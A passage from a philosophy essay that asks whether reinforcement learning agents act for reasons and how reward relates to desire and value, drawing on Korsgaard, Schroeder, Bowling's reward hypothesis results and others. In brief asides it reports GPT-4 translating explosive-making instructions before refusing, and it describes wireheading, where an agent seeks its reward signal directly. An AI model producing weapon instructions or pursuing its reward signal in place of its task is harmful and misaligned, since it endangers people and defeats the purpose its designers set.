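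The contrast with model-free learning makes this plausible. An agent that searches forward represents the risk of cancellation, which counts against accepting the shift given that the agent wants to be paid, whereas a model-free agent's stored value for accepting does not represent what is good or bad about it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a similar ability, that of modelling how things would turn out if one acted differently, as the essential property of agency itself. This would apparently exclude the simple Q-learners that Butlin counts as agents.

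Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, the ability to choose actions by working out the value of their outcomes. Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by acting for a reason. If calculating outcomes were enough, calculations in a person's motor system, which she can neither experience nor reflect on, might also count. When Ana picks up a box, her brain predicts its weight and tightens her grip to match. That prediction supports a tight grip, given that she wants to hold on to the box, but few people would call it her reason.

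Dung therefore requires that the reasons belong to the agent. He proposes two conditions that are together sufficient for this. The first is that the agent has beliefs, which means roughly that it can combine its information with different goals and with other information, and can adjust it in light of new evidence. The second is that the agent can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. He thinks some present or near-future model-based learners might have beliefs in this sense. He leaves open whether reflection is necessary, or whether a system could come to own its reasons in some simpler way.

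People often act sensibly without any view about their reasons. Butterfill gives the example of someone running for a bus that is about to leave. She may be trying to reach the door in time or hoping that the driver will see her and wait, and she may not know which. Butterfill thinks that actions like this occur because they are in fact reasonable. He counts an action as done for a reason only when it occurs partly because the agent takes it to be reasonable. A model-based learner could produce many actions like the runner's, so if Butterfill is right, it could match much of what people do without ever doing anything for a reason.

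### Korsgaard's stronger demand

In Korsgaard's view, reflection makes reasons possible. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) compares human beings with other animals. She thinks that an animal perceives its surroundings as already calling for certain responses, so that it sees one thing as to be eaten and another as to be avoided, and that these perceptions cause it to act. Human beings are also aware that a perception or desire is inclining them to act, and this awareness gives them what she calls reflective distance. Once Ana notices that the thought of the money is inclining her to accept, she has to decide whether to act on that inclination. The money becomes her reason if she endorses the inclination, and otherwise remains only an influence on her.

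Korsgaard allows that animals act. As Kohler (2021) explains, she thinks their instincts serve as their principles, but that they cannot choose between different grounds for action. On her view, humans have to choose, and by choosing they make the action their own. Korsgaard writes that a twitch comes from a muscle and a slip comes from the ice, but walking comes from the person as a whole. According to *Acting for a Reason* (2008), someone who acts for a reason is motivated by a consideration and is also conscious that it is appropriate to respond to it in that way.

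Her description of animals would also fit a Q-learner quite well. A high stored value marks the offer as something to accept, and the agent does not consider whether to accept it on that ground. Model-based search adds information about consequences, but the agent still takes the action with the highest total value. Even an agent that decides when to stop deliberating, as in the metalevel framework, evaluates only whether more deliberation would improve its choice, not whether reward is a good reason to act.

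McAninch (2014), in *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle*, reports an example that Korsgaard uses against Davidson's kind of account. A man has been conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink and believes one is in front of him. His belief and desire cause his action, but they do not make sense of it. Korsgaard argues that conditioning him to use a drinks machine instead would make his behaviour correct without making him any more rational. To be rational, he would also have to see for himself how the belief and the desire fit together, and act because he saw it.

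A model-based learner that wanted a drink would stop putting coins in the pencil sharpener once it learned that no drink came out. Unlike the conditioned man, it can tell a useful connection from a useless one, so the example is less damaging to reinforcement learning than it may seem. The learner is therefore sensitive to whether an action works, but Korsgaard also wants the agent to understand that the action's working is a reason to do it.

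### The regress of deliberation

Railton objects that nobody could satisfy Korsgaard's demand. McAninch illustrates the problem with a person who wants more satisfying work and believes that a new job would provide it. Korsgaard would say that if the desire and the belief simply cause her to look for a job, she has been blindly conditioned to do so, and that she must also recognise that they give her a reason. But this recognition could also simply happen to her, because of other attitudes she has never examined. If she then has to recognise a reason for the recognition, the same problem arises again without end.

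Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make a related argument about deliberation. Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. Ana thinks about Saturday because the decision matters and her manager wants an answer. If acting for a reason always required earlier deliberation, she would first have had to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do that. Requiring only that she could have deliberated leads to a similar regress, because that possible deliberation would also be done for reasons and so would need another possible deliberation behind it.

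Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to respond to reasons through processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary. They argue that once we accept that such processes exist, we can see that they are everywhere. Deliberation helps people respond to reasons in difficult cases, but it is not the source of their ability to do so.

Korsgaard sees the threat of a regress and tries to stop it with principles that are part of acting itself. One is the principle of taking the means to one's ends. Anyone who acts is already trying to follow this principle, so she needs no further reason to do so. McAninch responds with a dilemma. If following the principle requires a person to recognise that it applies and gives her a reason, the regress continues. If she can follow it without recognising this, then people can be guided by something without recognising it as a reason, and it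 is no longer clear why acting for a reason should require such recognition. Korsgaard seems likely to choose the second option, since she writes that a person's principle is "embodied" in what she takes to be a reason. She could add that such a person is still active in a way that a conditioned animal is not, but she would need to explain this activity without appealing to another act of recognition.

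The regress argument answers one objection to the reinforcement learning view, that a learned value moves Ana before she has reflected on it. Something has to move her before she reflects. The argument also applies to the metalevel framework, in which an agent treats each step of thought as a decision. The agent cannot think about every such decision first, and a learned policy for when to think is the kind of non-deliberative process that could end the regress.

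The regress argument does not show that the process is reinforcement learning, or that every process of this kind responds to reasons. The overtrained rats that kept pressing their lever were not deliberating either, so a defender still has to say what distinguishes responding to a reason from acting out of habit. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* discusses a promising middle position, in which a person can respond to a consideration as a reason without representing it as one. But this position requires a reductive account of reasons, one that explains what a reason is in other terms. A reinforcement learning theorist might try to supply one by appealing to reward. Whether that could work depends on what normative reasons are, which the regress argument does not address.

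### Beliefs and desires in human decisions

Davidson's theory assumes that beliefs and desires are real states that cause behaviour. If people lack such states in the form the theory requires, it would be unfair to fault a reinforcement learner for lacking them too. In *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, Burnston argues that it is far from obvious where to find these states in current scientific models of decision-making.

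He challenges a common picture in which one mental system reasons about what to do in abstract, sentence-like terms and forms an intention, which the motor system then carries out. If this picture is right, the two systems should meet somewhere. But neuroscientists have found abstract activity related to decisions in many parts of the brain, mixed with information about perception and movement. An intention also specifies less than a movement needs. An intention to grasp the ice cream leaves open whether it is in a cone or a bowl, but the hand has to form one particular grip.

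Burnston prefers a model in which possible actions compete. Seeing an object activates the actions it allows and their expected results, and several of these build up at once until one crosses a threshold. In one set of experiments, people who had to start reaching before they knew which of several targets was the right one first moved towards a point between the targets, as if they had prepared more than one movement. In another experiment, people choosing between foods kept looking at all the options until just before they decided, but gradually looked more at the one they would choose. If Ana tells herself she will help on Saturday, this makes helping more likely to win this sort of competition, but does not determine the result.

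Burnston thinks the word "intention" covers several kinds of state, including sentences, images of a result and links between objects and movements, and that none of them does everything the causal theory expects of an intention. He also thinks some explanations that mention intentions do not cite a cause. He calls this view pluralism, and he does not conclude from it that people have no intentions. He thinks people can often answer for a decision without knowing how their brains made it. For example, someone who has a beer because it sounds good and he has no work to do knows his reasons for having it.

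Reaching for targets and choosing snacks are very different from deciding between a friend and a paid shift. Burnston suggests that images of future results and learned sequences of actions could extend the model to planning, but he calls it an open question how much of human action the model can explain. He also answers Korsgaard only in part. He suggests that a person's reflections on her desires may be further competitors, which would explain how they influence her but not what gives them any authority over the other competitors.

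Burnston's argument still weakens one objection to the reinforcement learning view. An agent does not have to contain sentence-like beliefs and desires to resemble a person, and a reinforcement learning agent could easily have a competition that value influences. But the argument also makes it harder to say that what people call their reasons are simply learned values, because if he is right, no single mechanism corresponds to the way people talk about their reasons.

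### A formal test of intention

It may be possible to find out what an agent intends without locating an intention inside it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention with which an agent acts, using a causal model of its decision. The basic idea is to imagine that the agent would get a certain outcome even if it did something else. If the alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, the outcome was its reason for acting as it did. In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

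E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as it would be under π]

Here U is the agent's total utility, and E is the expected value according to the agent's own beliefs. Removing any outcomes from the set must also make it fail the test. The full definition applies the same restriction to the circumstances in which the agent gets each outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming to him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

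The definition can also distinguish Ana's two reasons for helping. Suppose getting the move done is worth 5 to her, borrowing the van is worth 1, and the shift is worth 4.

Help: 5 + 1 = 6

Take the shift: 4

Take the shift, with the move certain to get done anyway: 4 + 5 = 9

Take the shift, with the van hers to borrow anyway: 4 + 1 = 5

If the move were certain to get done without her help, she would take the shift, so she helps in order to get it done. She would still help if she were certain to get the van either way. Guaranteeing the move is enough to make her take the shift, without also guaranteeing the van, so the van is only a welcome side effect. If the move and the van were worth 3 each and the shift 2, guaranteeing only one of them would not make her take the shift, but guaranteeing both would, so she would intend both.

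Ward and colleagues use beliefs to handle a well-known example of a deviant chain. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle, so he did not intend this death. Davidson's climber is harder, because he knows who is on the rope. The definition applies to decisions, so using it requires already knowing whether the climber decided to loosen his grip, which is the question in dispute.

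The researchers also give a version that relies only on behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. Agents trained only on such levels kept running to the right even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of them, so getting the coin was not enough on its own to explain why they ran. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course, so by this test they intended to get the coin.

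Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that behaves optimally under every such intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems do not always meet these conditions. In one of their experiments, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

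The definition is also hard to apply to Ana's promise. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision could affect, but Ana made her promise before the decision, so the decision cannot affect whether she made it. Her decision does affect whether she keeps the promise, but the test would require her to keep it while she is at work, which is impossible if she promised to help in person. An observer could instead imagine a different past, in which the friend had released her from the promise, and consider whether she would still help. If she would not, the promise made a difference to what she did. That could be because she thought she owed her friend something, or because breaking promises has always ended badly for her.

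## Reward, desire and motivation

If Ana keeps her promise only because breaking promises has always ended badly for her, a reinforcement learning theorist would say that broken promises have brought her little reward. But nobody scores Ana's actions the way the game scored DQN's moves. A person receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out for herself how good they are. The neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, whom Haas cites, call this the paradox of reward.

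### Signal, value and object

"Reward" can mean a training signal, the r in the learning rule, which adjusts an agent's stored values after something has happened. People also use the word loosely for a learned value, which moves the agent to act before any signal arrives. In everyday speech, a reward is the thing someone wants, such as a holiday after a hard year. Suppose Ana wants her friend's move on Saturday to go well. That outcome is different from the learned value that may get her out of bed that morning, and from the burst of dopamine that may serve as a training signal when her friend thanks her.

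In textbook reinforcement learning, the training signal is also what the agent tries to maximise, but engineers sometimes separate the two. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a reward can define a task or act as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task faster. For example, a designer who only cares whether a robot goes through a door might give it a point for every step towards the door.

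Suppose Ana has to choose between a future in which the move goes well but she always believes it was a disaster, and one in which it is a disaster but she always believes it went well. The second would give her more of any reward signal that depends on her beliefs. If she cares about her friend, she will still choose the first. So the signal is not what she wants, although she may have acquired her desires through signals like it.

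The online essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains how this can happen. Suppose a child gets a reward of 5 from eating sweets. Her prediction for sweets rises until it reaches 5, and the error is then 5 − 5 = 0. Years later, she learns that sweets work by setting off certain signals in her brain. Thinking about those signals would predict the same reward, but there is no error left to correct, so the learning rule gives the signals no value of their own, and she goes on wanting sweets.

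This outcome is likely but not certain. If an unexpected reward arrives while a person is thinking about the reward signal itself, she may come to want the signal. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent seeks its reward signal directly instead of through the things that normally cause it. The essay suggests that most people have a weak drive of this kind, since they like to feel good but also care about other things.

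### Desire as reward

Timothy Schroeder's reward theory of desire, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly, identifies desires with states of the brain's reward system. On this theory, Ana wants the move to go well for its own sake if her brain treats the move's going well as a reward. Seeing or thinking that it is going well helps produce the reward signals that drive learning. The theory gives the right answer about the two futures because the desire is for the move to go well, even though the signal is part of what makes her state a desire.

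Haas compares this with theories on which a desire is a disposition to act. Such theories have trouble with desires about the past. Ana can wish that her friend's last move had gone better, though she cannot do anything about it now. Schroeder can also explain why strong desires tend to win out. They produce stronger reward signals, which have a greater effect on the part of the brain that selects movements.

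Schroeder's theory covers only what people want for its own sake. He acknowledges that it does not explain wanting to take the bus for the sake of the environment, or wanting to smell the cat litter to find out whether it needs cleaning. Haas proposes a broader theory, in which to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, consciously or not. On this theory, Ana can want her train to be on time, which has no reward of its own but helps her reach her friend.

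The broader theory may count too much as desire. On this theory, an overtrained rat that presses a lever because of a high stored value wants to press it, even if the food has made the rat ill. That is defensible, since a smoker who has come to hate cigarettes may still want one, but it makes desire a poor guide to what someone cares about. Aronowitz would add that the theory is also incomplete, because she thinks people's values lie partly in how they divide up situations.

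### Pleasure as a representation of value

*Pleasure and Desire*, by Carruthers, explains desire through pleasure. When Ana imagines her friend settled in the new flat, the parts of her brain that evaluate things respond with some pleasure, which becomes part of what she imagines. Her desire is this pleasant representation of the outcome. It need not be conscious, since sugar and fat in the gut produce reward signals that nobody notices.

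Many philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, saying that a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or to continue. Carruthers replies that people often enjoy finishing a tedious job. Someone moving boxes, for example, is pleased to put down the last one but does not want to go on putting down boxes.

Carruthers also has to explain why Ana does not simply want the pleasure. In *On Valence* (2023), he considers a rival theory in which pleasure is a command to get "more of this!", where "this" is the pleasant experience. If pleasure and displeasure underlie every decision, the rival theory implies that people always act to get experiences for themselves. Ana would then have a reason to choose the future with the false good news. Carruthers holds that pleasure instead represents its object as good. When Ana enjoys the thought of the move going well, the move itself seems good to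 her, just as redness seems to belong to a tomato and not to the experience of seeing it.

If pleasure represents something, it can also misrepresent it. Carruthers thinks pleasure carries information about adaptive value, roughly what helps a creature survive and reproduce. Suppose helping her friend does nothing for Ana's survival or for any children she may have. Her pleasure at the prospect would then be inaccurate, but she would hardly conclude that she had been wrong to want to help. Carruthers can reply that people do not experience pleasure as being about adaptive value, and that his account explains how pleasure works without telling anyone what to want. That seems right, but it means Ana has no reason to judge her desire by the standard that makes it accurate or inaccurate.

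### Rewards as evidence

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that nothing in a person can be both the reward signal and the target of learning. If the target is a set of innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury, then love and science are only ways of getting more of those signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. If the target is whatever people have come to want for its own sake, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, it is unclear how they came to want it, because acquiring a new goal looks like learning, and learning already needs a target.

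His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value. Light on the retina gives a person evidence about how far away a tree is, but she sees the distance, not the light. In the same way, a pleasant afternoon with a friend gives Ana evidence that such afternoons are good, and her mind tries to estimate how good they are, not to collect signals. A signal from a button would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and she could disregard it once she knew where it came from.

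The usual learning rule still works on this view. If o is the signal, θ (theta) is the hidden fact that fixes basic value, and u_θ is the basic value of a step, the agent's estimates can approach the right values as long as the signal is correct on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

If an afternoon with a friend has a basic value of 4, and four such afternoons produce signals of 2, 6, 3 and 5, the signals average 4 and Ana learns the right value. But if a doughnut has a basic value of 1, and its sugar always adds 3 to the signal, she will learn a value of 4 however many doughnuts she eats.

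In de Font-Reaulx's example, a person wants a doughnut, reads "600 calories" on the label and wants it less, without tasting it. He takes this to show that reasoning can revise values directly. However, a forward search can explain the same change. If the person already dislikes the idea of gaining weight, the label changes only their forecast of what eating the doughnut will lead to.

A better test would hold the predicted reward fixed. Suppose Ana learns that a new medicine has been making every conversation at work feel delightful, and she will be taking it for years. If pleasant feelings were her target, the news would give her no reason to value the conversations less. If she does value them less, she is treating the feelings as evidence of the conversations' value. Many people probably would value them less, though they might just dislike having artificial feelings. *We Don’t Know Our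 Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, another online essay, appeals to the more common experience of being disappointed by something one thought one wanted. This could mean that people are learning about their own values or, more simply, that they predicted the reward badly.

It is also hard to say what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx does not claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. He imagines Kurt, whose mind optimises for holiness, and says that we could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing were holy. Basic value is whatever quantity a person's mind optimises for in this way. But then it is unclear what makes the doughnut's signal misleading. Under the formula, a signal is misleading only if it differs from a true value, and Kurt's psychology does not provide one. Whether people can work out that their ends are mistaken is a further question about reasoning.

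### Moved by a judgement

People sometimes seem to act because they judge that they should, without wanting to. Suppose Ana has promised to help a friend move boxes on Saturday. She wakes up tired, her friend has been irritable all week, and the thought of the boxes gives her no pleasure. She remembers her promise, concludes that she ought to go, and goes. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that we can say such a person wanted to go, but he argued that this may only mean that her judgement motivated her. Her desire would then be a result of her reasoning rather than a precondition for it.

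The opposing view goes back to David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone. Someone who did not care about promises could agree that they had made one and still stay in bed. So if the thought of her promise gets Ana out of bed, a Humean will say that she already cared about keeping promises, her friend, or being reliable.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* contains a similar reply. Someone who says "I didn't want to exercise, but I did it anyway" must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. The essay describes this as almost a tautology, because it uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another. Nagel could agree that Ana had a desire in that sense, since his claim was about where the desire came from.

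Schroeder's theory makes the disagreement easier to test. If desires are states of the reward system, then Ana either had such a state before her judgement or did not. It would count against Hume if people whose reward systems had never responded to promises still kept their promises once they saw that they should.

Carruthers describes how judgement could affect motivation through feeling. Beliefs change how pleasant things are, so wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good, and jumping out of an aeroplane may be terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether a person thinks her parachute works. Ana's conclusion that she ought to go could similarly make staying in bed feel unpleasant, and this feeling could get her up. A Humean would still ask why the conclusion affects her in this way. Hume was right about her if it does so because she cares about promises, while Nagel was right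 if understanding what she owes her friend is enough. Evidence that feelings play a part in her decision does not show which of them is right.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning also assumes that everything an agent aims at fits on one scale. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A reward function can capture these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

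1. Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
4. Continuity: if B is between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
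5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to any two prospects multiplies the difference between them by the same factor.

For example, if a good Saturday is worth 4 more than a bad one, and a train journey has a factor of 0.9, then a good Saturday that starts with the journey must be worth 3.6 more than a bad Saturday that starts with it.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. They ensure that a number can represent how good a whole history is. The condition about first steps makes it possible to build that number out of separate rewards. If t is the first step, h is the rest of the history and u is utility, then

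u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Some familiar attitudes break these conditions. Suppose Ana would like an extra £10 but would not accept even the smallest risk of breaking her promise to get it. She ranks keeping the promise and getting £10 first, just keeping the promise second, and breaking it last. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and last outcomes to be exactly as good as the second. No gamble is, because she thinks any gamble that risks breaking the promise is worse than just keeping it, and one with no risk is better. Bowling and colleagues show that the goal of maximising one thing within a limit on another can break both continuity and independence.

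Abel and colleagues had already found small tasks that no reward can express, if the reward depends only on the current state and action. In one of them, an agent has two states and two actions, and must take each action in exactly one state. For instance, Ana may want to spend one of the next two Saturdays helping her friend and the other at work, in either order. Her policy says what to do on each Saturday. With separate rewards for each, the totals satisfy

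(help, work) + (work, help) = (help, help) + (work, work)

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If the two fair plans are worth 10 each, the two unfair plans are worth 20 between them, so at least one is worth 10 or more. No choice of rewards can make both fair plans better than both unfair ones. The trouble is that whether she should work on the second Saturday depends on what she did on the first, which breaks the condition about first steps.

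A modeller can solve this problem by adding what Ana did on the first Saturday to the description of the second. The limit therefore comes less from Ana's goals than from how much information her states include. Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments and found that, in nearly every setting, reward could express only some of them. Tasks that reward cannot express are therefore not rare, though adding information to the state may often make them expressible.

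Bowling and colleagues also consider the objection that real people constantly break rules like these. They answer that a person's goals are separate from how well she pursues them. This is fair if the hypothesis is about goals that a rational agent could have, but it doesn't show that Ana's goals are among them.

### Values without a common measure

Completeness is harder to satisfy by redescribing the situation. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that completeness rules out goals that involve incomparable values. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They ask what "currency" a person could use to measure both a walk on the beach and breakfast.

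Being indifferent between two options is different from having no ranking of them. Suppose Ana thinks about the move and the shift for a long time and finds neither better. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the shift would make it better than the move. But when her manager adds £5 to the pay for the shift, she is no more inclined to call it better. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), takes this as a mark of incommensurable options, where neither is better but they are not equal. Chang describes some such options as "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equal.

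Perhaps Ana has exact values for both options but can only estimate them roughly. If her estimate could easily be wrong by £50, an extra £5 will not settle which she values more. Chang replies with the example of a person who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. Neither tastes better to her, and a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what she could be missing about her own taste. The example is persuasive for simple tastes but less so for Ana, who does not know how either Saturday will turn out.

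Raz also argues, without relying on close comparisons, that refusing to exchange certain things for money is part of valuing them. Ana may miss an evening with her friend to work a shift, but she would be insulted if somebody offered her the same money just to stay away from her friend. Someone who saw no difference between the two offers would not understand friendship. A reward function can treat the offers differently, because one is a job and the other is a bribe. But if Ana would refuse the bribe at any price, her preferences raise the same problem with continuity as her refusal to accept any risk to her promise.

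An engineer can avoid a single scale by giving an agent several rewards with no rate of exchange between them, but the agent needs some other way to choose when they conflict. Walasek and Brown (2023) suggest in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people compare options only by particular "covering values", which may depend on their goals or current state. Ana might compare the move and the shift as ways of being a good friend one day and as ways of paying the rent another day. This would explain how she chooses without a universal scale, but something still has to determine which comparison she makes.

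### A common currency in the brain

Ana will spend Saturday somewhere, whether or not one option is better. The neuroeconomists think her brain gives each option a number on a single scale, which they call a common currency. This could be true even if Raz and Chang are right that the options themselves have no such ranking.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that people usually compute a value for each option. Given a choice between an orange and a car, a thirsty person may take the orange and a person who needs to travel may take the car, and neither has to know what an orange is worth. People can also use short cuts such as the "priority heuristic", in which they compare options on the most important point and stop if the difference is large enough. If Ana first asks whether she has made a promise, she may decide without considering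 the pay.

Hayden and Niv add that different ways of asking people what they prefer give inconsistent answers, which is strange if the answers all come from one stored value. A theorist who says that the value changes with each question can no longer use it to explain anything that recent events and choices do not already explain. Brain activity that rises with value is also ambiguous evidence, because attention and preparation for movement rise with value too.

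Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the common scale. He cites brain regions that respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and whose activity predicts how people trade some of these goods against others. The link to trade-offs is harder to explain by attention alone, although attention can also change what people choose. He also argues that without a common scale, it would be very difficult to store all the trade-offs people make. *Evaluative Cognition* supports him with an argument about memory. If an outcome may have or lack each of thirty features, there are more than a billion possible combinations. A brain that could only rank outcomes would need to store a position for each combination, while one that could add values would need about thirty numbers, plus a few for exceptions such as ice cream after a pickle. This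 is a good reason to expect the brain to store values as numbers if it keeps a complete record of its preferences, but Hayden and Niv think it often works out a preference only when it needs one.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly, seem to work without values. In rock, paper, scissors, such a method might learn to play each move a third of the time, but Hayden and Niv point out that these probabilities are not the values of the moves. Sripada replies that the method still adds up all the rewards, whether they come from food or safety, and uses the total to change the policy. The agent therefore uses a common currency when it learns, if not when it chooses. This reply supports the common currency but not valuationism, which requires values at the moment of choice.

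Sripada argues similarly about short cuts. He grants that a person using one does not compare the options by their overall value, but points out that people have to choose which short cut to use. He cites experiments by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which a model that learns the value of each strategy explained people's choices better than three simpler models. He proposes that people also use value to decide which of their mental systems to trust when these disagree. He admits that the evidence is not decisive. The results are relevant to how Ana came to ask about promises first, but they don't show whether she assigns a number to her promise when she does.

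Sripada has a stronger answer to the charge of inconsistency. Suppose half of all employers prefer a friendly candidate, A, and half a hard-working one, B. If a second friendly candidate, S, applies, B still gets about half of the choices, while A and S share the rest. A is now less popular than B, although neither has changed. Sripada explains this with a model in which attention moves between friendliness and hard work, and each option gains value when it does well on the quality receiving attention. When attention is on friendliness, A and S both gain, and chance decides which of them wins. People could therefore use a single scale and still make choices that no fixed set of values would produce. Such choices may violate Bowling and colleagues' conditions, so Ana may not be maximising any reward function, even if her brain uses a common currency.

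## Whether ends can be revised by reasoning

In textbook reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function before training starts, and the agent learns to get as much reward as it can. People seem to discover that they were pursuing the wrong thing, but the agent never does. After a year of Saturday shifts, Ana might conclude that she has cared too much about money and too little about her friends. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning could lead her to that conclusion or only show her how to get what she already wanted.

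### Reasoning about means only

Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On the view many philosophers take from him, Ana can work out by reasoning that a shift will earn her money, but not whether money is worth wanting. Reasoning supports only the advice to take the means her ends require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this advice is itself a standard, which would apply to Ana even if she did not care about following it. Someone who doubts that there are objective standards should therefore doubt this one too, and the historical Hume may have doubted it.

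A Humean can still criticise an end. If Ana wants more money only because she believes her rent is going up, and it is not, her desire rests on a mistake. A person can also give up one end for another, such as leisure for a career that matters more to her. A reinforcement learning agent can make both corrections. A model-based learner drops a goal when it finds that the goal does not lead to reward, and adding up rewards lets an agent weigh one end against another. If these are the only ways to correct an end, a fixed reward function does not exclude any part of practical reasoning.

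### Working out what an end is

Aurel Kolnai defended the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962). According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, he held that all genuinely practical reasoning concerns ends. Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* lists him and Wiggins among the critics who object that the usual model of deliberation treats the end as fixed and covers only the choice of means. If Ana can afford her own flat only by working every weekend, she may look for better-paid work or ask whether she still wants the flat.

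Wiggins gives the example of a person who wants to be a good friend, an end too vague to act on until she works out what it involves. On his reading of Aristotle, working this out is partly an intellectual problem, so people can get it wrong. A self-indulgent man's choices show that he has misconceived the end, even if he is very good at getting what he wants. Wiggins also takes from Aristotle the idea that we wish for the good because we think it good, rather than the reverse.

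A designer could reward an agent for being a good friend, but the program would need some test for good friendship, and the agent would learn which actions pass it. In Wiggins's account, the person deliberating is asking what the test should be.

In his 1994 book *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Henry Richardson tried to show how people can deliberate rationally about their ends. Garver's review, which has the same title, describes the obstacles Richardson faced. People seem to take their ends as given when they deliberate. Their ends conflict, and without a common measure it is hard to see how they could choose between them rationally. Justification also has to stop somewhere, apparently at an ultimate end that nothing else supports.

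Richardson replies that people revise their ends while deciding what to do. In one of Garver's illustrations, someone who wants to be a doctor finds law school more appealing as she sees more of medical training and work. As for a common measure, Richardson thinks the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrongly assumed that our firmest judgements must also be our most general ones. Ana may be surer that she should not let this friend down than she is of any principle about friendship or welfare, and she can revise the principle to fit. Deliberation also doesn't have to stop at any particular end, because the person deliberating decides when she has gone far enough. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, starts from the specification of ends and extends the account to ends that people value solely for their own sake.

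A Humean can always explain an apparent change of ends by supposing a background desire that stayed the same. On this view, the would-be doctor wanted interesting, respected work all along, and found that law was a better way to get it. Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, follows this kind of explanation through a series of changes. Someone wants a blender, thinks about it and decides on a food processor, so the Humean might say she really wanted a glitzy kitchen appliance. Then she decides to spend the money on expensive spices, so the Humean might say she really wanted excitement in the kitchen. If this continues, the Humean eventually has to suppose a desire for happiness, which gives no guidance until she has worked out what her happiness would consist in, and working that out is the reasoning about ends that the background desire was meant to replace.

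### Learning what matters from experience

The Humean might instead stop at pleasure, which looks more definite than happiness. Millgram thinks this gets the role of pleasure wrong. He describes Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. One tree had lost nearly all its leaves, and she tried to save it because replacing it would be expensive. The tree recovered, and Michelle found the work thrilling. She came to want to care for trees, then to want the challenge of nursing living things back to health, and she planned her next job around that challenge.

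On Millgram's account, Michelle's pleasure was evidence that the work was worth doing. He compares pleasure to the conviction a person has when she opens the fridge and sees the milk. Conviction guides her beliefs, but her goal is truth. If her goal were conviction, she could spend her days with persuasive people who would convince her of all sorts of things. Pleasure, like conviction, can mislead, and Millgram's example is drug addiction.

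Millgram later defended this kind of learning in a 1997 book, which argues, in Millgram's summary, that "we learn what matters from experience". Buckareff, in *Practical Induction*, raises an objection. A man who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness predicts that he will enjoy the next one, and he already wants a beer he will enjoy. This prediction and his existing desire explain why he goes to the pub, so he has not acquired a new end. Millgram answers that people do not have desires general enough to cover unfamiliar parts of life, so predictions made there have no existing desire to combine with. Buckareff is not certain that this reply is adequate.

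Reinforcement learning offers another reply to Millgram, and a fairly good one. A learner can come to value tending trees without any prior desire about trees, as long as its reward function responds when a tree recovers. But Millgram's Michelle could find out that her thrill had misled her, whereas in the textbook algorithm the reward cannot mislead the agent about what is worth having, because it defines what the agent is trying to get.

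### Sripada's argument

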